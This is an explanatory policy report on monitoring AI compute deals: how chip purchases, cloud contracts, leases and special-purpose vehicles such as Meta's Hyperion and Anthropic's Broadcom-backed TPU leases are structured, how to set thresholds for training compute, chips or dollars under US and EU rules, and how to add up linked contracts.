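# Monitoring large AI compute financing and contracts: which transactions must be reported

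## How large AI compute is bought, leased and financed

Developing an advanced artificial intelligence model takes a lot of computing power, or compute: specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Few developers own all the compute they use. They buy some chips, rent others from cloud companies, and lease chips and buildings that outside investors paid for. Sellers, landlords, lenders and auditors hold records of these arrangements, and a government that wants to monitor AI development can require some of them to report what they know. It must choose a reporting trigger, the condition that makes a transaction or a company reportable. The choice is hard because the company that trains a model is often not the one that buys the chips or borrows the money.

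Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. By November it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

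Training is a long series of calculations that adjust a model's internal numbers to improve its answers. Each arithmetic step is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of these operations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A cluster is a group of such chips, often tens of thousands, connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one job.

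Training compute is the number of chips times their speed times the running time. A chip rated at 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days if it achieves 40% of that speed in practice. A cluster of 100,000 such chips does about 3.5 × 10^26. The calculation doesn't depend on who owns the chips, so a lab that rents the cluster for 100 days can train the same model as a lab that bought it.

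Most rented AI compute comes from hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle, are the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, though Meta builds mainly for its own use. Neoclouds, such as Lambda and Nscale, are smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, often bought with borrowed money.

### The forms a deal takes

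A large compute deal usually takes one of six forms, or stacks several of them. The table gives the typical parties to each.

| Form | Who signs | Who pays | Who owns the chips | Who trains | Outsiders with a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase | Buyer and chip or server maker | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer or its cloud customers | Seller, shippers, customs, auditors |
| Cloud contract | AI lab and cloud company | AI lab | Usually the cloud company | AI lab | Cloud company, auditors |
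| Data-centre lease | Tenant and landlord | Tenant | Tenant, its customer or a leasing company | Tenant or its customer | Landlord, landlord's lenders, electricity utility |
| Loan secured on chips | Borrower and lenders | Borrower, usually out of customers' rent | Borrower, unless it defaults | Often the borrower's customer | Lenders, their lawyers and advisers |
| Corporate bond | Company and bond investors, through a bank | Company, out of its general income | Company, if it spends the money on chips | Company or its customers | Banks, rating agencies, investors |
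| Special-purpose vehicle | Vehicle, its investors and the tenant | Vehicle at the start, tenant over time through rent | Vehicle, if it finances chips | Tenant | Investors, guarantor, advisers |

A plain purchase seems the easiest of these transactions to monitor because the seller knows the customer and the number of chips, but the buyer may rent the chips to another company. UA.News, citing Fortune, reports in *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* that Anthropic signed agreements between May and October 2026 worth up to $120.5 billion for computing on Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns. Nvidia's sales records would list SpaceX as the customer, and only the later cloud contracts would connect the chips to Anthropic.

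Cloud contracts also vary widely in how firmly they bind the customer, so a $100 billion contract may be effectively a debt or something closer to an option. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If Anthropic uses less than these minimums, it must pay the difference, according to the prospectus (the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public) quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. However, Anthropic can leave the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027, and Nscale bills only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

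Loans and bonds differ in how much the lender learns about a company's chips. A lender who takes chips as security has a reason to count them and know where they are, because it may have to sell them. A buyer of ordinary corporate bonds relies on the whole company's income and has no such reason. When a company pays for a data centre directly, without borrowing, no lender has records of it. Fortune's *Meta’s $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street’s hottest new investment* (2025) notes that Meta, Google and Microsoft traditionally paid for data centres this way.

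A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is a separate company set up to own one project and borrow money for it. Of the six forms, it is the least familiar and separates the buyer, borrower and user the most.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

Hyperion is a data-centre campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta put it into a joint venture with funds of Blue Owl Capital, on terms set out in Meta (2025). Blue Owl is a private-credit firm, which means it lends or invests outside the banking system and negotiates directly with the other side.

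Meta contributed land and half-built structures to the venture. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received about $3 billion from the venture. The funds then owned 80% and Meta 20%, and each side agreed to pay its share of roughly $27 billion in development costs, or about $21.6 billion for the funds and $5.4 billion for Meta.

Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling bonds in a private offering arranged by Morgan Stanley. The main buyer that Meta named was the investment firm PIMCO, and Fortune reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion. Fortune describes the joint venture, under the name Beignet, as the issuer, whereas Meta counts the debt as part of the capital that Blue Owl raised. Meta is not the borrower in either account, but someone applying a reporting rule would have to decide which company is.

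Once construction ends, Meta leases the entire campus, initially for four years with options to extend. Investors paid for a campus that should last decades, so Meta reassured them with a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. Such a guarantee is a promise to make up the loss if an asset is worth less than an agreed value when a lease ends. In a hypothetical case where the agreed value is $20 billion and the campus would sell for $15 billion when Meta leaves, Meta would owe the venture $5 billion, or less if the guarantee's cap is lower. The agency S&P rated the bonds A+, which Fortune attributes to Meta's backing.

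Meta is thus part-owner, construction manager, tenant and guarantor, and presumably the company that will train on the site. Many outsiders also hold documents on the project. Besides the bondholders and S&P, Meta names an insurance broker, an engineering consultancy, a commercial adviser and four law firms. The $27 billion covers buildings, power, cooling and connectivity but not chips, so Meta has to obtain those some other way. A regulator with the complete bond file would therefore know how large a cluster the campus could power, but not whether any chips were installed there.

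### The chip leases for Anthropic

The financing vehicle behind Anthropic's 2026 expansion owns chips but no buildings. In late May, The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that Apollo and Blackstone were arranging roughly $36 billion of debt to buy Google's TPUs, which Anthropic would lease, and that the debt would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the debt in the signed deal at $34.5 billion, for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor).

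Broadcom, which develops the TPUs with Google, already had agreements covering the purchase of the racks that hold the chips and their lease to a customer. On 8 June 2026, it arranged for an investor partner to take over these agreements. The new vehicle, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and repays the debt. Apollo's structured-finance arm, Atlas SP Partners, put in $800 million of equity and so became the vehicle's effective owner, according to 董's article *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn.

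If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom then covers whatever the senior lenders, who are repaid first, have not recovered. Epoch AI's figures show that this promise lowers the cost of borrowing. Senior lenders supplied $24 billion at 5.75% and another $6 billion at one percentage point above US Treasury yields. The remaining $4.5 billion, which Broadcom does not support and which is repaid after the rest, costs 8.5%.

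Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, rather than at signing, with around $24 billion due to be released by summer 2027. A report filed at signing would therefore come more than a year before some of the hardware, while reports of each release would come at almost the same time as the chips. This makes the releases a better record for judging when a lab will have a working cluster.

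Broadcom disclosed the arrangement in its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion, but named neither the customer nor the investor partner. The Next Web had already named Anthropic, Apollo and Blackstone in May, while the deal was still being arranged. In a joint announcement with Broadcom and Blackstone on 9 June, Apollo (2026) confirmed that Anthropic was the customer and said that the systems would go into sites of the cloud company Fluidstack.

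Those sites have their own financing. Epoch AI counts five projects with about $15.2 billion of debt and 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. At Lake Mariner, one of the five, the developer TeraWulf completes the buildings, Fluidstack rents them for an initial ten years, Anthropic pays Fluidstack, and Google backs Fluidstack's rent. The borrowers in this one expansion of Anthropic's computing power are a chip-owning vehicle and the project companies at the five sites, not Anthropic itself. A rule requiring lenders to report loans to AI labs would therefore miss all of these loans.

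In a larger deal on 26 October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion to another new vehicle, which will buy Broadcom chips and networking gear and lease them to Anthropic from 2027 (Khaleej Times, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, 2026). Broadcom's promise is narrower this time. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom covers the difference, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and leave $11 billion uncovered.

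### Three purposes of monitoring

A government might want reports on such deals to learn who can train frontier models (the most capable of their time), to keep computing power out of countries under export restrictions, or to protect the lenders and investors who would lose money if AI revenue fell short of expectations. Each aim calls for a different document from the June deal, though people often conflate the three.

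Anthropic's five-year lease is the most useful document for identifying who can train models, because it names the lab that gets the use of more than a gigawatt of chips. The loan leads only to a shell company with no researchers. The same aim would justify reporting Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX, which provide chips without a shell company. Even the lease shows only how much capacity Anthropic has, not how much of it goes to training. Apollo's release on the deal (2026) described the systems as being for "training and inference" (inference means running a finished model for users). Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides it, but estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026.

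Export control of the racks' sale and delivery depends on what the racks are, who receives them and in which country. Anthropic announced its programme as American infrastructure, so the initial delivery raises little export control concern. After a default, however, Broadcom could have the racks sold, and the identity and location of the new owner of a gigawatt of advanced chips would matter a great deal. There may be few buyers. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune, according to UA.News, that TPUs are harder to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them.

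The reason to report the debt and Broadcom's guarantee is to protect lenders. The unsupported $4.5 billion deserves attention because of its risk. The guarantee does because of its size, since together with the October deal it exposed Broadcom to up to about $72 billion of potential liability in under five months. The rating agency Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned, according to Khaleej Times, that the risk would grow if it did several such deals in quick succession. Anthropic's use of the racks matters here only if it affects the rent. If Anthropic had paid cash for the same racks, it would have the same ability to train models, but there would be no loan or guarantee to report.

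## Setting a size threshold in dollars, chips or computing operations

A size threshold makes a deal, a cluster or a training run reportable once it exceeds a set amount. It is the simplest kind of reporting trigger, but a government still has to choose whether to set the threshold in dollars, chips, a cluster's speed or the total operations in a training run. Different people know each of these figures, and they learn them at different times.

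### What each unit measures

The parties to a deal know its price when they sign, and a banker or accountant can compare that price with a threshold without knowing anything about chips. But the same sum can buy very different things. A $10 billion threshold would make both Meta's Hyperion campus and Anthropic's June 2026 chip lease reportable, although only Anthropic's deal supplies computing power.

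Buyer and seller also know the number of chips at signing. A plain count treats a new chip and a five-year-old one alike, so a sensible rule weights chips by speed. One way is to convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP) instead. For a single chip:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

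A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, but less precisely. An H100 does about 495 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second, which gives a TPP of 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It does about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the H100's speed at a different precision. An order for 1,000 H100s has a total TPP of about 15.8 million.

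A cluster's computing power is the combined speed of its chips, in operations per second. The chip order is a good guide to it, but nobody can confirm it until the chips are installed and connected. Because the racks in Anthropic's June deal arrive in stages, the cluster or clusters built from them will cross any limit some time after the signing.

Of the three units, training compute tracks a model's capabilities most closely, but it appears in records last. There is no figure until a lab plans a training run, and the figure is not final until the run ends. Lennart Heim (2024) points out in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that developers still know it well in advance, because a run on tens of thousands of chips is too expensive to start without a budget. They can estimate it from the model's design and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters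 (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the data, then by six. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data would need about 10^26 operations. Chip sellers and banks have neither number, so applying a limit on training compute to purchases and loans requires converting it into chips or money.

### From operations to chips to dollars

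The formula for training compute also works backwards, from a planned run to the number of chips it needs:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a lab wants to do 10^26 operations in 90 days on H100s rated at 10^15 operations a second, and the chips achieve 40% of that speed in practice (their utilisation). Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, and the lab needs about 32,000 chips.

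Assuming an installed H100 costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, 32,000 of them cost $1.6 billion to buy. Renting that many for 2,160 hours uses about 69 million chip-hours. Heim used a price of $1.80 per H100-hour in 2024 and called it rather optimistic. At that price the rental costs about $125 million, and at $3 an hour it would cost about $208 million.

The law firm Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* puts the cost of 10^26 operations at only about $70 million. A lab could get near that figure by training in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's rated speed and so halves the chip-hours needed. At Heim's price, this would cost about $62 million. Technical choices that don't appear in any contract can therefore change the cost of the same amount of training compute by a factor of two.

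The larger gap is between buying and renting. Buying the chips in this example costs 13 times as much as renting them, because the run lasts only three months and the $50,000 spent on each installed chip would pay for more than three years of rent at $1.80 an hour. Even at $30,000 per installed chip, buying would cost nearly eight times as much. A single dollar threshold therefore can't serve both. With a $1 billion threshold, a government would learn of the purchase, but a lab could rent enough computing power for seven such runs without reporting anything. A $100 million threshold would also cover the rental, but it would require a report on every purchase of 2,000 H100s, even though that many chips would take almost four years to do 10^26 operations.

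Separate thresholds for purchases and rentals help, though neither dollar figure converts exactly into computing operations. A purchase price measures how fast a lab can compute, while a rental bill measures how much computing it can do in total. If the lab in the example wanted to finish in 30 days, it would need 96,000 chips, which would triple the purchase price to $4.8 billion but leave the rental bill at $125 million. A rental contract's total value also doesn't indicate how soon the lab can use the computing. A lab could spend $125 million on 32,000 chips for 90 days or on about 1,600 chips for five years, and only the shorter contract would let it train a large model soon. A rule for rentals should therefore count the spending, or better the chip-hours, within a fixed period such as 90 days, instead of the contract's total value.

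### The American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first living example of a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal. The order, available on govinfo, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from two groups. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

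Until Commerce defined its own limits, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It also applied to computing clusters housed in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations a second.

One part of the order told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that paid them to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Under the provisional test, a model qualified only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. If regulators measure cluster speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the second threshold corresponds to 100,000 H100s. A foreign lab that rented 32,000 H100s for somewhat more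 than 90 days would exceed the training threshold but not the cluster threshold, so the cloud company would not have had to report it.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster, and left biological models to a separate survey. It raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that a cluster's machines be in one data centre.

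The proposal had one reporting trigger for large clusters and another for large training runs, which suits an industry where one company often owns the chips and another trains on them. For the chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, SpaceX would have reported the cluster if it was large enough, and Anthropic would have reported any training run above the limit. It is less clear who would have reported the racks that a leasing vehicle owns and Anthropic uses, because the duty applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which plausibly describes both the vehicle and Anthropic.

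The cluster limit was also high relative to the limit for training runs. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at 40% utilisation, would do 10^26 operations in 29 days. The 32,000 H100s in the example are less than a third of that size, so their owner would not have had to report them as a cluster, even though a lab could train a reportable model on them in three months. The government would have depended on the lab to report the training run.

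BIS also refers to a theoretical maximum for "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their bit length. At 8-bit precision, 50,000 H100s reach 10^20 operations a second. A limit in TPP would have avoided the ambiguity.

Reports were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October and had to cover plans for the following six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report had to confirm this for seven further quarters before it could stop filing. This schedule gives the government early notice of runs planned months ahead, but not of a run that a lab decides on just after a deadline. If a lab decided on 20 April to start a 90-day run on 1 May, its notice would be due on 15 July, two weeks before the run ended. Its answers to the government's questions could arrive after the model was finished.

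BIS expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours of work a year in total. That is a light burden for companies that can spend $125 million on one training run. The penalties were also light. According to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, violators faced a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Prison might deter an executive, but the fine is less than 0.01% of that rental bill.

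The proposed rule lost its basis when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September 2025, BIS's published agenda still listed it among rules at the final stage (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*, 2025). That listing did not require anyone to report, and BIS had not issued a final rule by then.

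The United States also used the 10^26 limit in the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system of export controls on advanced chips that the Biden administration issued in its last days. Besides chips, the rule restricted exports of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the developer kept them private and had used more than 10^26 operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, according to Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*.

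The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead selects models by their ability to carry out cyber operations, which agencies are to measure with a classified benchmark. The administration asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before they share it with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline. Testing ability measures danger more directly than counting operations does, but agencies can only test a model that already exists, so they can't use the test to decide which deals a chip seller or lender must report.

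### The European threshold and a much lower proposal

The European Union's AI Act sets its limit at 10^25 operations of cumulative training compute, a tenth of the American figure. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this limit has "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its developer. Heim stresses that this is a presumption, since compute is one indicator and regulators can take others into account. In the example, a lab needs about 3,200 H100s for 90 days to reach the limit. Renting them costs around $12.5 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

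Aaron Scher and colleagues set a far lower threshold in a 2025 proposal for an international agreement on AI development. They would require owners to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, the number in two ordinary AI servers. A 16-chip cluster would need almost 500 years to perform 10^26 operations. The low limit makes more sense as a way to stop people from hiding a large cluster in pieces, since someone would have to connect 2,000 unregistered 16-chip clusters to get the 32,000 chips in the example. However, the register would be much longer and would presumably include many universities and small companies with no plans to train a frontier model.

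The table converts these limits at $50,000 per installed H100 and $1.80 per chip-hour. For training runs, it gives the number of chips needed to finish the run in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Limit | Law or proposal | H100s | Cost to buy | Cost to rent for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run, 10^23 operations, mainly biological data | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 32 | $1.6 million | $125,000 |
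| Training run, 10^25 operations | EU AI Act | 3,200 | $160 million | $12.5 million |
| Training run, 10^26 operations | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) and 2024 Commerce proposal | 32,000 | $1.6 billion | $125 million |
| Cluster, 10^20 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) and 2024 Commerce proposal | 100,000 | $5 billion | $389 million |
| Cluster, 10^20 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic | The same, on the other reading | 50,000 | $2.5 billion | $194 million |
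| Cluster, 16 H100-equivalents | Scher and colleagues | 16 | $800,000 | $62,000 |

Purchases at the biological and small-cluster limits involve so little money that a bank or an auditor would have no reason to notice them. Only the chip seller or the cloud company could reliably report deals of that size.

### Whether training compute is a good measure

Heim's case for compute thresholds rests mainly on scaling laws, the observed relationship between training compute and a model's performance. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more harm. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold therefore usually ends up with a weaker model, whereas a developer can lower a benchmark score without weakening the model. Heim adds that a cloud company can check a customer's total usage without seeing the model's design or data. In transaction reporting, a supplier's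 records can therefore confirm or contradict what a lab declares.

Compute predicts a model's error rate better than it predicts the model's danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that average prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could hardly do arithmetic until compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps result from how testers score answers, for example by giving no credit for one that is almost right. For a regulator the dispute matters less than it might seem, because an attack that almost works is very different in practice from one that works. Nobody can identify the number of operations at which a given danger begins, so choosing 10^26 over 10^25 is largely a choice about how many companies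 to supervise.

Training compute is also hard to measure because there is no agreed standard for what to count. Published estimates usually include only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from a very large body of general data. Suppose a lab uses 8 × 10^25 operations for that run, 3 × 10^25 for further training on particular tasks and 1 × 10^25 to have another model write training examples. The published estimate would usually be 8 × 10^25. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the EU counts all these activities, which would give 1.2 × 10^26. The Commerce proposal defined training to include later stages, but it applied the limit to a "training run" and did not say whether a lab must add successive stages together.

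California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a model as new if someone fine-tuned it (trained it further for a purpose) with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Such later training matters more now. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes later stages as needing far less compute than pre-training, which fits the models of 2023 better than recent ones that learn by trial and error on huge numbers of tasks. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, and no training threshold covers that. Chips and chip-hours have an advantage over operations per model because a supplier's records include the capacity a lab uses at every stage. But those records also include the capacity that serves ordinary customers, so they will overstate the amount used for training.

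### How a threshold ages

Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date. As chips get cheaper, a fixed limit in operations gradually covers less wealthy developers, while a fixed limit in dollars allows more computing before a developer must report. If rents fell by half, for example, a lab could do twice as many operations before reaching a $125 million rental threshold. Heim considered falling prices a real but slower problem than the growth of spending on frontier models and the improvement of algorithms.

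Anthropic's accounts show how much spending has grown since 2023. A limit of 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of virtually every model in use when BIS wrote its proposal, but it is now small beside one lab's half-yearly budget. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At $1.80 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that would pay for about 4.7 × 10^27 operations, or 47 runs of 10^26. If Anthropic paid twice as much for each operation, the money would still cover more than 20 such runs. Much of it went on experiments rather than finished models, and nobody outside the company knows the size of the largest run.

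Better algorithms, however, reduce the compute needed to match a given model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that these improvements have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. If that pace held for the three years after Executive Order 14110, there were four doublings. A lab could then match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 by using about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

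Supporters of compute thresholds reasonably treat them as a first filter for deciding where a government should look more closely, and they expect the government to update them. Catching some harmless models is acceptable because the next step is only a report or a test. Missing dangerous models that fall below the threshold is a more serious problem, so this approach works only if someone moves the threshold in the right direction.

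Both the American order and the EU Act provided for updates to their thresholds, but neither settled whether the thresholds should rise or fall. A government that wants to keep covering models above a fixed level of ability has to lower its threshold as algorithms improve, from 10^26 operations to about 6 × 10^24 after three years on the figures above. A government that wants to cover only the few most advanced developers has to raise it. Training compute for notable models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024, and three more years at that rate would raise a threshold of 10^26 to between 6 × 10^27 and 1.3 × 10^28. By now, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of at least a thousand.

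BIS leaned towards raising its threshold, writing that updates might limit how many more companies had to report as the industry grew. The EU Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim objects to the mention of hardware, and he is right about capability, because a cheaper chip lets more people afford 10^25 operations but doesn't make a model trained with that many operations more capable.

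Whether the threshold rises or falls over time should depend on the purpose of the reports. If a government wants early notice of new abilities, a rising threshold is enough, because the largest developers will usually reach them first. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that this lead may give others time to prepare defences before cheaper models catch up. If the government is worried about one particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, and more companies will have to report until supporters can no longer argue that the burden is light.

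A rule for transactions also depends on prices, so whoever maintains it would have to recalculate the dollar figures whenever chip prices or rents changed much, even if the limit in operations stayed the same. It would be easier to write the rule for chip sellers and cloud companies in TPP and chip-hours, which they can take from their own records, and to use dollars only for lenders and others who don't know what the money buys.

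## Adding up linked contracts, sites and owners

A buyer can easily avoid a threshold that applies to each contract separately by signing several small contracts instead of one large one. An aggregation rule prevents this by adding up linked transactions, sites or owners and comparing the total with the threshold. It is hard to decide which links should count and to find someone who has the information to identify them.

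American banks have applied such a rule to cash for decades. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank must report to the Treasury any cash deposit or withdrawal of more than $10,000. If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, neither deposit is large enough to require a report on its own. But the Treasury's regulations treat them as one if the bank knows that both are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must then report the $11,000, even if the customer sent an employee with the second deposit.

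Deposits of $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday would still escape the report. In 1986 Congress therefore made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to split cash transactions to avoid a report, even when the money is legal. Intent can be hard to prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and learned that the casino would have to report a large cash payment, so he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each at several banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting was illegal. Congress dropped that requirement within months, but prosecutors must still show that a person meant to avoid the report.

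A one-day window would miss compute contracts that a lab signs months apart. A better model is a related rule for businesses such as car dealers, which must report cash payments over $10,000 and add up a customer's instalments over a year. A ban on splitting contracts to avoid reporting would be harder to enforce than the ban on splitting cash payments. Someone who takes $9,000 to each of five banks in a day has few innocent explanations, but a lab may rent from several cloud companies because none of them has enough chips. The aggregation rule would therefore have to catch most cases by itself.

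### Four ways to count the same contracts

Suppose a government requires companies to report compute rentals above $100 million, and a parent company has three subsidiaries. Subsidiary A signs a $60 million contract for chips in Ohio in March 2026 and a $50 million contract for chips in Texas that November. Subsidiary B signs a $70 million contract at the same Ohio site in February 2027, and subsidiary C signs an $80 million contract in Norway in May 2027. At the prices and speeds in the earlier example, the total of $260 million pays for about two training runs of 10^26 operations, though no single contract would pay for one.

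| Counting method | Totals | Contracts reported | Who can do the adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each deal | $50 million to $80 million | None | Either party |
| Each signer, by calendar year | A: $110 million in 2026; B: $70 million and C: $80 million in 2027 | A's two | The signer |
| Each site | Ohio: $130 million; Texas: $50 million; Norway: $80 million | The two in Ohio | The site's operator |
| Ultimate parent, by calendar year | $110 million in 2026; $150 million in 2027 | All four | The parent, or a supplier that knows who owns its customers |

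Counting by calendar year can miss linked contracts signed on either side of the new year. If A had signed its second contract in January 2027 instead of November 2026, its yearly totals would have been $60 million and $50 million, and it would have had nothing to report. A rolling 12-month period would still count both contracts together. Counting by site depends least on company structure, since the operator of the Ohio site can add up its contracts without knowing that A and B are sister companies. But it would also combine the contracts of unrelated customers renting in the same building.

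Only counting by ultimate parent catches everything in the example, but it also catches companies the rule isn't aimed at. A carmaker with 20 subsidiaries that each rent $6 million of computing for ordinary business would reach $120 million and have to report. The government could ignore contracts below, say, $5 million, but a much higher cutoff would again let linked contracts go unreported.

The AI diffusion rule, which BIS never enforced, used several of these counts at once. Under one of its exceptions, a shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s) required advance notice, according to JD Supra. The same exception capped each recipient's total at 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year, across any number of shipments, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). For a company with a worldwide authorisation,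 BIS would have counted the chips owned by the company "and all its subsidiary and parent entities", according to the regulatory text on CustomsMobile. The company could have placed no more than 25% of this total outside a list of allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country off the list.

### The export rule of November 2026

The United States now has an aggregation rule for rented computing power. BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect when it was published on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS takes comments, until 19 January 2027.

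Since 2023, US export controls had barred companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but those companies could apparently still rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of such chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

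Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The limit is the computing power of about 758 H100s, or four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 system. At $50,000 per installed chip, 758 H100s cost about $38 million. These chips would take about a year to do 10^25 operations and more than ten years to do 10^26, so the rule applies to far less computing power than a frontier training run needs.

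The limit applies to the total the data centre provides, so a buyer can't avoid it by splitting an order into smaller shipments. If a data centre already rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, a supplier needs a licence to send that data centre even one more covered chip. But TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental doesn't count. A Chinese company would be over the limit if it rented 800 H100s for a week, but under it if it rented 700 for five years.

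BIS also counts "linked data centers" together. It defines these as sites whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", and a digital connection is enough. If three linked sites each rent 300 H100s to the same Chinese company, the total is 900 and the rule applies. Three sites that the same operator runs separately would not obviously count as linked, so the operator has to examine how it manages its network as well as what it owns.

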